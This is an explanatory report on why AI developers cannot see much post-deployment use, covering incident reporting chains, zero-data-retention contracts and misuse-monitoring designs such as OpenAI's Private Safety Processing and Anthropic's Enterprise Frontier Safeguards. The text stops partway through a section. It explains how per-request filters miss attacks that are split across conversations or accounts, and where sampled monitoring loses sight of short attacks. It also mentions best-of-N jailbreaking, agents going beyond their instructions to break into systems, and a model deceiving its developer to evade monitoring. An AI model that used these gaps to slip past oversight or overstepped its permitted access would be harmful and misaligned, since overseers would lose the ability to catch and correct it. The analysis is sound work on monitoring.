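# Observability gaps in field evidence about deployed and open-weight AI models

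## Field evidence and the safety arguments that use it

Field evidence is information, other than test results, about how an AI model behaves and how people use it after release. It includes developers' conversation logs, customer complaints, lawsuits, news stories about incidents, and the accounts some developers publish of misuse they have caught. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), for example, covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

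AI developers often use field evidence to argue that a model is safe enough to sell. They reason that if the model were doing serious harm, somebody would have noticed and the developer would have acted. But developers cannot see much of how their models are used. An observability gap is use of a model, or harm from it, that the developer cannot see.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly caused it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near-harms. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, as does the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that runs its own incident monitor. California's law on frontier models mostly concerns deaths, injuries and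 catastrophes, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. A company using one of the narrower definitions could therefore truthfully report no incidents after many near-harms.

### A small safety argument

A safety argument is a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers usually call the written form a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case, unlike a checklist, has to argue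 for an outcome. Following good procedure is not enough, and the system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

Here is an invented one. A developer sells a model that answers pharmacists' questions about which medicines are dangerous together.

- Top claim: the model is acceptably safe for pharmacists who are checking drug interactions.
- Accuracy claim, in support: the model rarely gives a dangerous answer. Evidence: pharmacists marked its answers to 5,000 test questions and found three dangerous ones.
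- Catching claim, in support: when the model does give a dangerous answer, the pharmacist catches it before a patient takes the medicine. Evidence: in a trial, pharmacists caught 57 of 60 planted errors; and in a year of ordinary use, nobody has reported a serious incident.

The developer argues that if dangerous answers are rare and pharmacists catch nearly all of them, very few patients come to harm. It also promises to reassess if anyone reports a serious incident.

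Real safety cases run much longer and set harder targets. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a general chatbot that defines "unacceptable risk" as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument holds only within a stated scope, which includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. A copy of the same model running where the assistant cannot monitor it therefore falls outside the safety case.

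### Support and trigger

The pharmacy argument uses field evidence in two places. The quiet year serves as support for the catching claim, and the promise to reassess means that a future incident report would trigger a revision.

Field evidence is valuable support for a safety argument. A trial is short, and the pharmacists in it know that somebody is checking. A year of ordinary use includes unusual prescriptions, tired staff and questions that no tester thought of. But the developer's evidence is an absence of reports, which could mean either that no harm occurred or that nobody reported it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists treating sparse or missing data as absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts.

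Field evidence is supposed to trigger revisions that keep a safety argument true as the world changes. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for one of its stricter protection levels, Anthropic promised to keep monitoring how far the report's key points hold. Traditional safety engineers regard this as normal practice. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system goes out of service, and they fault AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. The literature supports this criticism. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that 10% or fewer tied their claims to monitoring in operation. Revision does happen, though. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic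 raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" after it found a gap in its safeguards.

A detection-dependent claim is a claim in a safety argument that fails if incidents go unnoticed. "No patient came to serious harm last year" is one, when the only evidence is that nobody reported any harm. "We will reassess in time" is another. The accuracy claim does not depend on detection, because the marks on those 5,000 answers stay the same whether or not anybody notices a poisoned patient.

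The promise to reassess does not protect against a misleadingly quiet year. An unreported poisoning makes the year look better than it was, and it also fails to trigger the reassessment.

### From harm to revision

Both uses of field evidence depend on the same sequence of events. Each step can fail in its own way.

1. Harm occurs. The chain can break here if the damage builds up so slowly that there is never an event to point to.
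2. Someone notices. The patient may put the illness down to age or bad luck.
3. Someone recognises the AI's part in it. The hospital may blame the pharmacist and never ask what was on the screen.
4. Someone identifies the model. The screen may show only the name of the pharmacy's software.
5. Someone makes a report. The pharmacist may fear for their job, or have no idea where such a report should go.
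6. The report reaches the developer. It may stop with the software company, a regulator or a local newspaper.
7. A record exists to investigate. Nobody may have kept the conversation.

Only after all seven can the developer find out what went wrong and revise its argument.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel through which incidents reach public databases, and they note that the biases at its stages multiply. A shocking chatbot reply passes through easily when an English-speaking user posts it online, but less striking harms mostly do not. This is why the detection probability, the chance that a developer learns of an incident and knows its model was involved, differs so much between kinds of harm.

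Field evidence is worst at capturing slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 child-related incidents drawn from public repositories. According to the paper, its counts probably run low because dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

Mengesha and colleagues used usage figures to estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year. The two figures don't count the same thing, since a conversation can go badly without leading to an injury, and the estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. Still, even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, it would be about ten thousand times the number of database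 entries.

Identifying the model is hard even for people who study incidents for a living. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, links each one to the provider and the deployer of the AI system, and only in a side check to the maker of a general-purpose model inside it. (The side check left the results unchanged, but that says nothing about whether the maker ever heard.)

Doctors and pharmacists have had official channels for reporting bad reactions to drugs for decades, yet most reactions can still go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites under-reporting rates as high as 94%. It also cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. There were 674 episodes over six years, and the national programme received reports of 4% of them. Few AI incidents have any of the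 advantages that this illness has for reporting: dramatic symptoms, trained observers and a form to fill in.

Developers that keep records can recover some of the evidence lost at the earlier steps, because they can search for incidents without waiting for a report. By scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts, Anthropic found three cases of its models breaking into outside systems during security tests, though the scan missed a fourth.

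### Who stands between developer and user

The developer in the pharmacy example may never deal with a pharmacist. A cloud company resells access to the model, a software firm builds it into a dispensing program, and a chain of pharmacies buys the program for its staff. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives real examples, such as Microsoft hosting a model from the French developer Mistral on its Azure cloud and the language-learning company Duolingo building a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. When one company fills every role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, much of this problem goes away.

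Each party sees different evidence. The cloud reseller processes every prompt and answer, but its customers expect it to respect their privacy, and it cannot see what an answer led to. The developer may not receive the reseller's data. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, the stored prompts and answers of customers who use its most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stay in Amazon's or Google's environment. The application builder knows what the product is for and receives its users' data. The employer sees what the answers led to. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. Hosts of these models range from large cloud companies to one person with a computer at home, and the developer may not know that they exist.

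An actor in the AI supply chain can usually see and control only what it directly manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). Developers therefore know how their models tend to fail but not what people will do with them, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, while users know what they are doing with a model but may not know how it fails. The EU AI Act divides duties along similar lines among the model provider, the system provider and the "deployer", who uses the system under its own authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that managing risk well requires coordination among all three.

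In hiring, evidence of harm may have to pass through several parties before it reaches the developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces what the Act requires each party to pass on. The developer gives documentation to, for example, a bank that builds a recruitment tool. The bank gives the tool and its instructions to a human resources department, which tells applicants what it decided and what role the AI played. Telling applicants this fixes step three of the chain for people who would not otherwise suspect that AI was involved. But all of this information flows towards the applicant. If the tool marks people down for having foreign-sounding names, the evidence is in the department's rejections, and it has to go back through the bank before the developer can learn from it.

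### Filters and pattern-finding

Developers who can watch use directly do not have to wait for reports. People tend to call all such watching "monitoring", but the word covers practices whose differences matter a lot once a customer refuses to let the developer keep data.

A real-time classifier is an automated filter that checks a request or response as it happens and can block it. For example, if someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the classifier scores the request as dangerous and blocks it. The classifier doesn't need an archive, so the developer can delete each message once it has been passed or blocked.

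Cross-request monitoring analyses many stored requests together to find patterns that no single request shows. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If a classifier blocks 299 of them and passes one, the one that passed looks harmless alone but is plainly part of an attack when seen with the others. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be visible only across requests, because the work is spread over many sessions and accounts. So can the use of stolen customer credentials, which shows up as a change from an account's normal behaviour.

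Sidhu and colleagues also describe an intermediate layer of slower, more expensive classifiers that recheck whatever the real-time filter flagged. These classifiers can spend more time on each case, but they still start from single flagged interactions.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough. Anthropic had a motive to argue this, because it was defending a 30-day retention rule that many customers found difficult. OpenAI has reached the same conclusion, according to an Anthropic employee quoted in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. The best-of-N case supports the conclusion without relying on either company's word. A developer that stores nothing, as under a zero-data-retention contract, can still filter each interaction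 but cannot look for patterns across them.

Where it is possible, cross-request monitoring considerably shortens the chain from harm to revision, because a developer that spots an attack in its own logs doesn't need a victim to notice anything or a stranger to work out which model was responsible. It helps much less in the pharmacy case, because a wrong answer about two medicines looks like any other confident answer, and the patient's illness never enters the log. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, whose downstream effects may not be visible to the companies that monitor them. Automated monitors also miss faults in the service itself. In a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of such faults, even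 though engineers were on hand to look for them.

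## What developers lose under zero data retention and enterprise privacy terms

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which a provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The last step from harm to revision depends on a record of them, and without it the developer also loses much of its chance to find problems in its own logs.

When the pharmacist types a question into the pharmacy's dispensing program, the program sends it to OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models.

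### One question, two accounts

If the software firm has an ordinary account, automated classifiers check the exchange and OpenAI adds an entry to an abuse monitoring log. The entry can include the prompt, the response and the classifiers' results. OpenAI says it does this by default for all API use and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect itself or others from harm.

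OpenAI may also have a second copy in what it calls "application state", the data that some features must store to work. The Responses API, for example, stores responses for at least 30 days by default. If a hospital complains within that time, OpenAI has a good chance of finding the exact answer its model gave the pharmacist.

If the firm has applied for zero data retention and OpenAI has approved it, the question still goes through the same model and classifiers still check it. But OpenAI leaves the prompt and response out of its log, and it does not store the response even if the program requests it. When the hospital complains, OpenAI can find the account name and the bill, but not the exchange.

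Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's computers still process a user's question in plain text, but OpenAI promises not to retain it afterwards. ZDR customers also become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. The customer may be the only company able to review the conversation later, and only if it keeps its own logs.

ZDR also doesn't cover everything a customer does. OpenAI may still store data for ZDR customers who upload files, fine-tune a model or send requests in batches. Anthropic's ZDR terms have similar exceptions, and its systems mostly don't block ZDR customers from using features that store data. If an employee signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a personal account, the employer's ZDR terms don't apply to that session. Developers can therefore still see some of what ZDR customers do, mostly by accident.

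### How the terms differ

The table compares the text that each provider keeps in order to catch abuse. It leaves out application state and images of apparent child sexual abuse, which have their own rules. The Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the Google entries from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The entries for the two resellers come from Microsoft, AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for renting models.)

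| Route | Text kept on ordinary terms | Text kept on the most private terms | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct | Everything, up to 30 days | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, direct, most models | Everything, up to 30 days; flagged text, up to 2 years | Flagged text, up to 2 years | Anthropic |
| Google's own models, most of them | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | None | Google |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft | A sample of suspicious traffic | None | Microsoft |
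| OpenAI's models through Amazon | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None | Amazon |
| Older Claude models through Amazon | None | None | Nobody |

OpenAI and Anthropic have different ZDR terms. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a ZDR customer's session as a likely violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI's standard ZDR terms have no such exception for text. Anthropic's two pages also give different retention periods for ordinary accounts. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default for most models, while the other page gives the 30 days in the table. Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026, with newer arrangements for customers who cannot accept that.

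Google may log flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms, and its employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, which gives them much of the effect of ZDR. For full ZDR, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers also have to turn off a cache that can hold data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours, and stop using certain features. For example, when a customer lets a model consult Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and answers for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this storage off.

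### When a cloud company holds the logs

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and OpenAI does not receive the prompts or the answers. Microsoft's software looks for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by people. Human reviewers can open only text that has been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access.

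Customers with sensitive data can apply to Microsoft for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft agrees, it stops human review and no longer stores text for that purpose, though automated checks may continue as each request comes in. If these checks suggest severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. An earlier version of Microsoft's guidance warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, a problem the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

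Amazon keeps no prompts or outputs for many of the models it resells. This is true of Claude Opus 4.8 whatever retention setting the customer chooses. If the dispensing program runs on Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor Amazon has a record of the pharmacist's question, and the software firm never had to request ZDR. A count of ZDR contracts would miss this traffic.

Amazon does not send the model's developer any text it keeps. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that to use Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon has since stopped sharing this data and now reviews flagged traffic itself. A safety argument written in June that assumed Anthropic could read Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock would have needed rewriting within six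 months.

Knowing which cloud company a customer uses isn't enough to tell who has the logs. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon in two ways. Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it on Bedrock. Google also offers both kinds of arrangement, but its documentation conflicts with Anthropic's. Google says customers who use Fable 5 on its cloud must agree to share their data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays with Google. A developer that claims to monitor its model should list the access routes where it does so.

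### What survives

A developer with ZDR customers still has several kinds of evidence.

- **Real-time classifiers.** These work just as they do for ordinary accounts.
- **Usage metadata.** The provider knows who the customer is, how much it uses the service and what it owes. A sudden jump in traffic might suggest that somebody has stolen the customer's credentials, though the numbers don't show what the thief is doing.
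- **Classifier signals.** Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. OpenAI's ZDR terms exclude "customer content" from the logs, and its wording seems to leave room for keeping classifier results. A developer can therefore learn that an account set off the cyberattack filter 40 times in a week, even if it cannot read any of the 40 requests.
- **Images of apparent child sexual abuse.** OpenAI scans images as customers submit them and keeps any that its classifier flags, for a person to review. ZDR makes no difference, because US law requires providers to report such material.

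Child abuse images suit this kind of monitoring unusually well because a single file can be identified on its own, whereas a single question about two medicines or a piece of software shows very little. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images.

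OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to become suspicious first, and the arrangement gives it no record of what the customer did before the notice.

### A project in pieces

The most important thing developers lose is the ability to see patterns across requests. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems compatible with zero data retention judge each interaction individually. OpenAI had a reason to point out this problem because it was introducing a product to fix it, but it was also describing a weakness in a service it already sold.

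The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may look like preparation for an attack.

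Considering a person's questions together can make an attacker much easier to identify. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 10,000 people who ask about software weaknesses is planning an attack, and that attackers are four times as likely as honest people to ask each of a series of questions. After one question, the chance that the person is an attacker is about 1 in 2,500. Blocking everyone at that level would turn away about 2,500 honest people for each attacker stopped, so a filter lets the question through. If the questions are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11 after five questions and 87% after eight. A filter that keeps no record of earlier questions would put the chance at 1 in 2,500 every time.

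Real evidence builds up more slowly because the questions are not independent. Professional network defenders ask the same series of questions as attackers, and for the same reason. Better records would help a developer decide whom to investigate, but they would not replace the investigation.

A real-time classifier can often see the earlier messages in a conversation, because programs that use an API commonly resend the whole conversation with each new message. The classifier loses that context when someone starts a new conversation or switches to another account, which is easy for anyone who knows about this limit.

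### Looking back

Developers also lose the ability to review traffic later. Under zero data retention, they check each request once, with the tools they have at the time. A developer that stores text can run improved classifiers on old traffic. Anthropic could search for past break-ins by its models only because it had kept the transcripts.

Incidents also become harder to reconstruct. If a hospital suspects that a patient took a dangerous combination of drugs on the model's advice, the developer cannot tell without the text whether the model gave a wrong answer, the program garbled a correct one, or the pharmacist misread the answer. Each of these errors needs a different fix. The software firm may have its own log, but it may be unwilling to share it if it could be sued.

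Zero data retention (ZDR) is only part of the problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete unflagged text from ordinary API accounts within about 30 days. If the hospital takes six weeks to suspect the drugs, an ordinary account is probably as empty as a ZDR one. For text that no classifier flagged, a developer therefore loses about a month of records under ZDR. Those records would be very useful during an attack in progress, but of little use when the harm takes a year to show.

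Developers also lose a way to catch their classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures are not specific to ZDR customers, and they don't measure how many people were wrongly banned and didn't appeal. But they show that automated flags need checking. A reviewer who cannot see the text has to rely on the classifier's output or ask the customer for a copy.

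Misses are harder to measure than false positives, because users don't appeal when a filter lets their requests through. Developers would normally estimate the miss rate by examining a sample of the passed traffic more carefully, but under ZDR they have no stored traffic to sample. Anthropic's exception for flagged text doesn't help, since misses are by definition unflagged. A developer could use the miss rate for ordinary accounts as an estimate, but a hospital's requests probably differ a lot from a hobbyist's.

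### Providers that cannot look

Some services go further than promising to delete data and use confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program and its data in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets the user's device check that the sealed area is genuine. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the device compares it with a published list. The device sends the request only if the fingerprint matches, and encrypts it so that only the sealed software can open it.

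In 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service built on similar principles, for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle alone. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users get AI help with their messages without Meta or WhatsApp reading them. These are consumer products, so developers can be unable to see how people use their models even without a negotiated enterprise contract.

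A safety filter can still work in such a system if it runs inside the sealed area. But the designers have to decide in advance what it may report to the outside, and staff cannot simply look up more detail after an incident. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. The talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Updates are difficult because a new filter has a new software fingerprint, which users' devices have to accept before the filter can check anything.

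### Why customers ask for this

Customers who refuse to let a provider keep their data often have a duty to refuse. A lawyer who lets outsiders read a client's papers may put legal privilege at risk. Banks hold information that could move share prices, and strict rules also govern who may see drug-safety reports. More than 100 companies advised Anthropic on its newer safeguards, and many told it that any human reviewer of their data would have to be one of their own employees. They also complained about the paperwork, because a company that adds a vendor with access to its data may have to notify all of its customers and change their contracts.

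The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits retention, requiring organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for their purpose. A provider can argue that catching criminals is a valid purpose, but The Next Web describes retention by providers as awkward to approve under the regulation and under the separate rules for health and financial records.

Stored prompts can also be stolen or demanded by a court, which cannot happen if no log exists. In 2025, while The New York Times was suing OpenAI, a federal magistrate ordered the company to preserve consumer chats and API calls that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted about four and a half months, according to *Who Reads Your Prompts* in the newsletter meshintelligence, and did not cover ZDR traffic. Ordinary customers' data could therefore be kept past the usual limit of "up to 30 days" because of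 a lawsuit in which they had no part.

These are strong reasons for keeping logs away from the provider, but weaker reasons for having no logs at all. Anthropic tells customers who handle American patients' records that they don't need ZDR if they use its service for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That service relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. A hospital may also want its own record of what an AI model told its staff, for the same reason it keeps patients' charts.

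### How much traffic this hides

A search found no public figure for the share of AI traffic under ZDR, and what providers publish gives only a rough outline. OpenAI has never offered ZDR on its consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic also excludes its consumer plans, so the use hidden by ZDR is mostly business use. A full total would have to include Google's exempt customers and everyone who uses an older Claude model through Amazon, but few of them would appear in a count of ZDR contracts.

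The hidden traffic also probably differs from the traffic developers can see. OpenAI and Anthropic approve ZDR customers individually, which probably keeps out many people who sign up to commit crimes but doesn't prevent honest mistakes or the use of stolen credentials. The customers with the best reasons to request ZDR include hospitals, banks and law firms, where a wrong answer can do great harm. A developer that judges its model only by visible traffic may therefore miss some of the uses where errors matter most, even if it sees many of its malicious users.

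## Monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' data

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced ways to look for patterns across a customer's requests without giving their employees access to the text. Anthropic had previously tried a simpler approach, insisting on keeping the text.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic had earlier said that offline monitoring, which analyzes stored traffic after the fact, was not a priority. By early 2026 it was reconsidering. One goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, was to write an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Company leaders received the report on March 29. Anthropic had promised to announce within six weeks whether it would set a new public goal, and on May 5 it said it would not. It explained that it was already working on retention for "certain future models" and did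 not think a public deadline would help.

On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of every prompt and output for its "Mythos-class" models, which at the time were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention to use these models but could keep ZDR for everything else. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded the access.

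Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a set of reasoning tests for AI, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the secret questions. Anthropic had adopted the rule to learn more about how people used its models, but the rule also deprived the public of an independent test of Fable 5.

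In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding patterns in text that its staff cannot read. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to soften its data retention requirement. On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which customers store the text themselves. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR. *Anthropic Drops Data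 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as Anthropic backing away after pushback from customers.

The interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, which called stored traffic essential. Soon afterward, Anthropic stopped storing it for some customers, about twelve weeks before the replacement reached public beta. Real-time classifiers still ran, and Anthropic chose which customers were eligible, so the added risk may have been small. But any safety argument that relied on finding patterns across requests did not hold for those customers that autumn.

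Both systems are now at least partly in use. OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers readers to one. EFS entered public beta in late November for customers who buy Claude from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, with Microsoft to follow. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

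### Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief with a hospital's stolen credentials asks an OpenAI model for help with a break-in, spreading the work over several conversations. If the hospital has ZDR with PSP, this happens:

1. The model answers each request, and real-time classifiers check it, as under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for closer inspection, or a sampling rule selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage that the hospital rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
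3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy. If the hospital has added its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot open the record with its key alone.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity. The hospital receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate with its own records, and can show them to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

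The details of storage come from Convective, which summarised OpenAI's guide for engineers. OpenAI described the rest in its August preview.

If OpenAI withdraws a customer's ZDR for a particular model, it can switch the customer to "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", which stores encrypted text on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI staff may not read that text unless the law requires it. OpenAI's terms therefore allow an exception to the August promise of ZDR for frontier models.

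PSP appears to store only part of the traffic. OpenAI's documentation for the version on its own servers likewise refers to flagged content and "a sample of requests". This is a problem because PSP is supposed to catch attacks made up of requests that look harmless individually. A classifier would flag few of them, so detection would depend heavily on the sample.

How much this matters depends on the length of the attack. At least two stored requests are needed to show a pattern. If the sampling rule picked one request in 20 at random (an invented figure), an attack of eight requests would leave two or more in storage about 6% of the time. An attack of 200 requests would leave about ten on average. AI agents can easily make that many requests in one task, so PSP should work much better against long automated attacks than against a careful person with a short list of questions. OpenAI could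 improve these odds by sampling whole sessions or by watching some accounts more closely, and it may already do so.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under EFS, the customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an account's credentials. They can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

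When the software finds something, it creates an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects the alert, opens the original conversations in its own storage and decides what to do. (Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case". The name is unfortunate, because these alerts are not safety arguments.)

EFS seems to cover more traffic than PSP because it analyses all activity in a window rather than a sample. That should help with operations like one in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations, handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Accounts differ on how long customers must store the text. The DeepLearning.AI article gives 30 days, as in the June rule, while The Stack reported that customers would apply their own retention policies.

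The developer, however, may learn less from EFS than from PSP. In its September announcement, Anthropic described alerts to the customer but none to itself, and it did not explain who would decide to suspend an account. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards. Two companies could then separate Anthropic from a serious case of misuse of its model.

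An auditor also can't tell who can read a customer's text just from knowing that the customer uses EFS. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and each customer chooses which to turn on, so the auditor would have to ask about each one.

In both designs, the developer's software has to read the text even though its employees cannot. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out in September that neither company had explained how its software would read data that the company claims it cannot see. Customers therefore have to trust that the software sends out only what the company has promised. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI lists these "trust boundaries" as a challenge of such designs. Confidential computing with remote attestation could reduce the trust needed.

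### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic also studies how people use its models without having analysts read individual conversations, using a system called Clio that it described in a December 2024 paper. A Claude model extracts facts from each conversation, such as its topic. Clio groups conversations with similar facts, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, since a rare topic might identify a person. Analysts see the remaining summaries.

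Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic then ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and found that the most common use was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. In June 2025 it reported, also using Clio, that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations involved emotional matters such as personal advice, counselling and companionship.

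Clio can provide evidence that PSP and EFS cannot, because it does not start from a list of forbidden activities. Anthropic used it to find harmful requests that its classifiers had missed, including some to translate harmful text, and harmless requests that they had wrongly flagged. In the pharmacy example, a summary could show the developer that patients as well as pharmacists were using the program. That use would be outside the scope stated in the safety argument, even if nobody had been hurt.

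But Clio needs conversations to analyse, and Anthropic excluded customers with ZDR from it. Its privacy rule also hides the individual conversations an incident investigator wants to see. If the model gives one pharmacist a fatal answer, Clio either includes the conversation in a large group about drug interactions or discards it because its group is too small.

The table compares who can see and do what. The EFS column describes a customer that has turned on all three options.

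| | 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR | EFS | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer | Anthropic |
| What text | Everything, for 30 days | Flagged exchanges and a sample, for 30 days | A rolling window of traffic | Conversations that Anthropic already keeps |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; some customers can add their own | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds a key | Customer | Anthropic |
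| Who may read the text | Approved reviewers, if flagged | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Nobody, in routine analysis |
| What the developer learns | The flagged text | Category and severity | Nothing announced | Summaries of groups |
| Who decides on enforcement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not announced | Anthropic, after further investigation |

### What an alert is worth as evidence

Suppose OpenAI receives a signal of high-severity cyberattack activity from the hospital's account. Several things could have happened:

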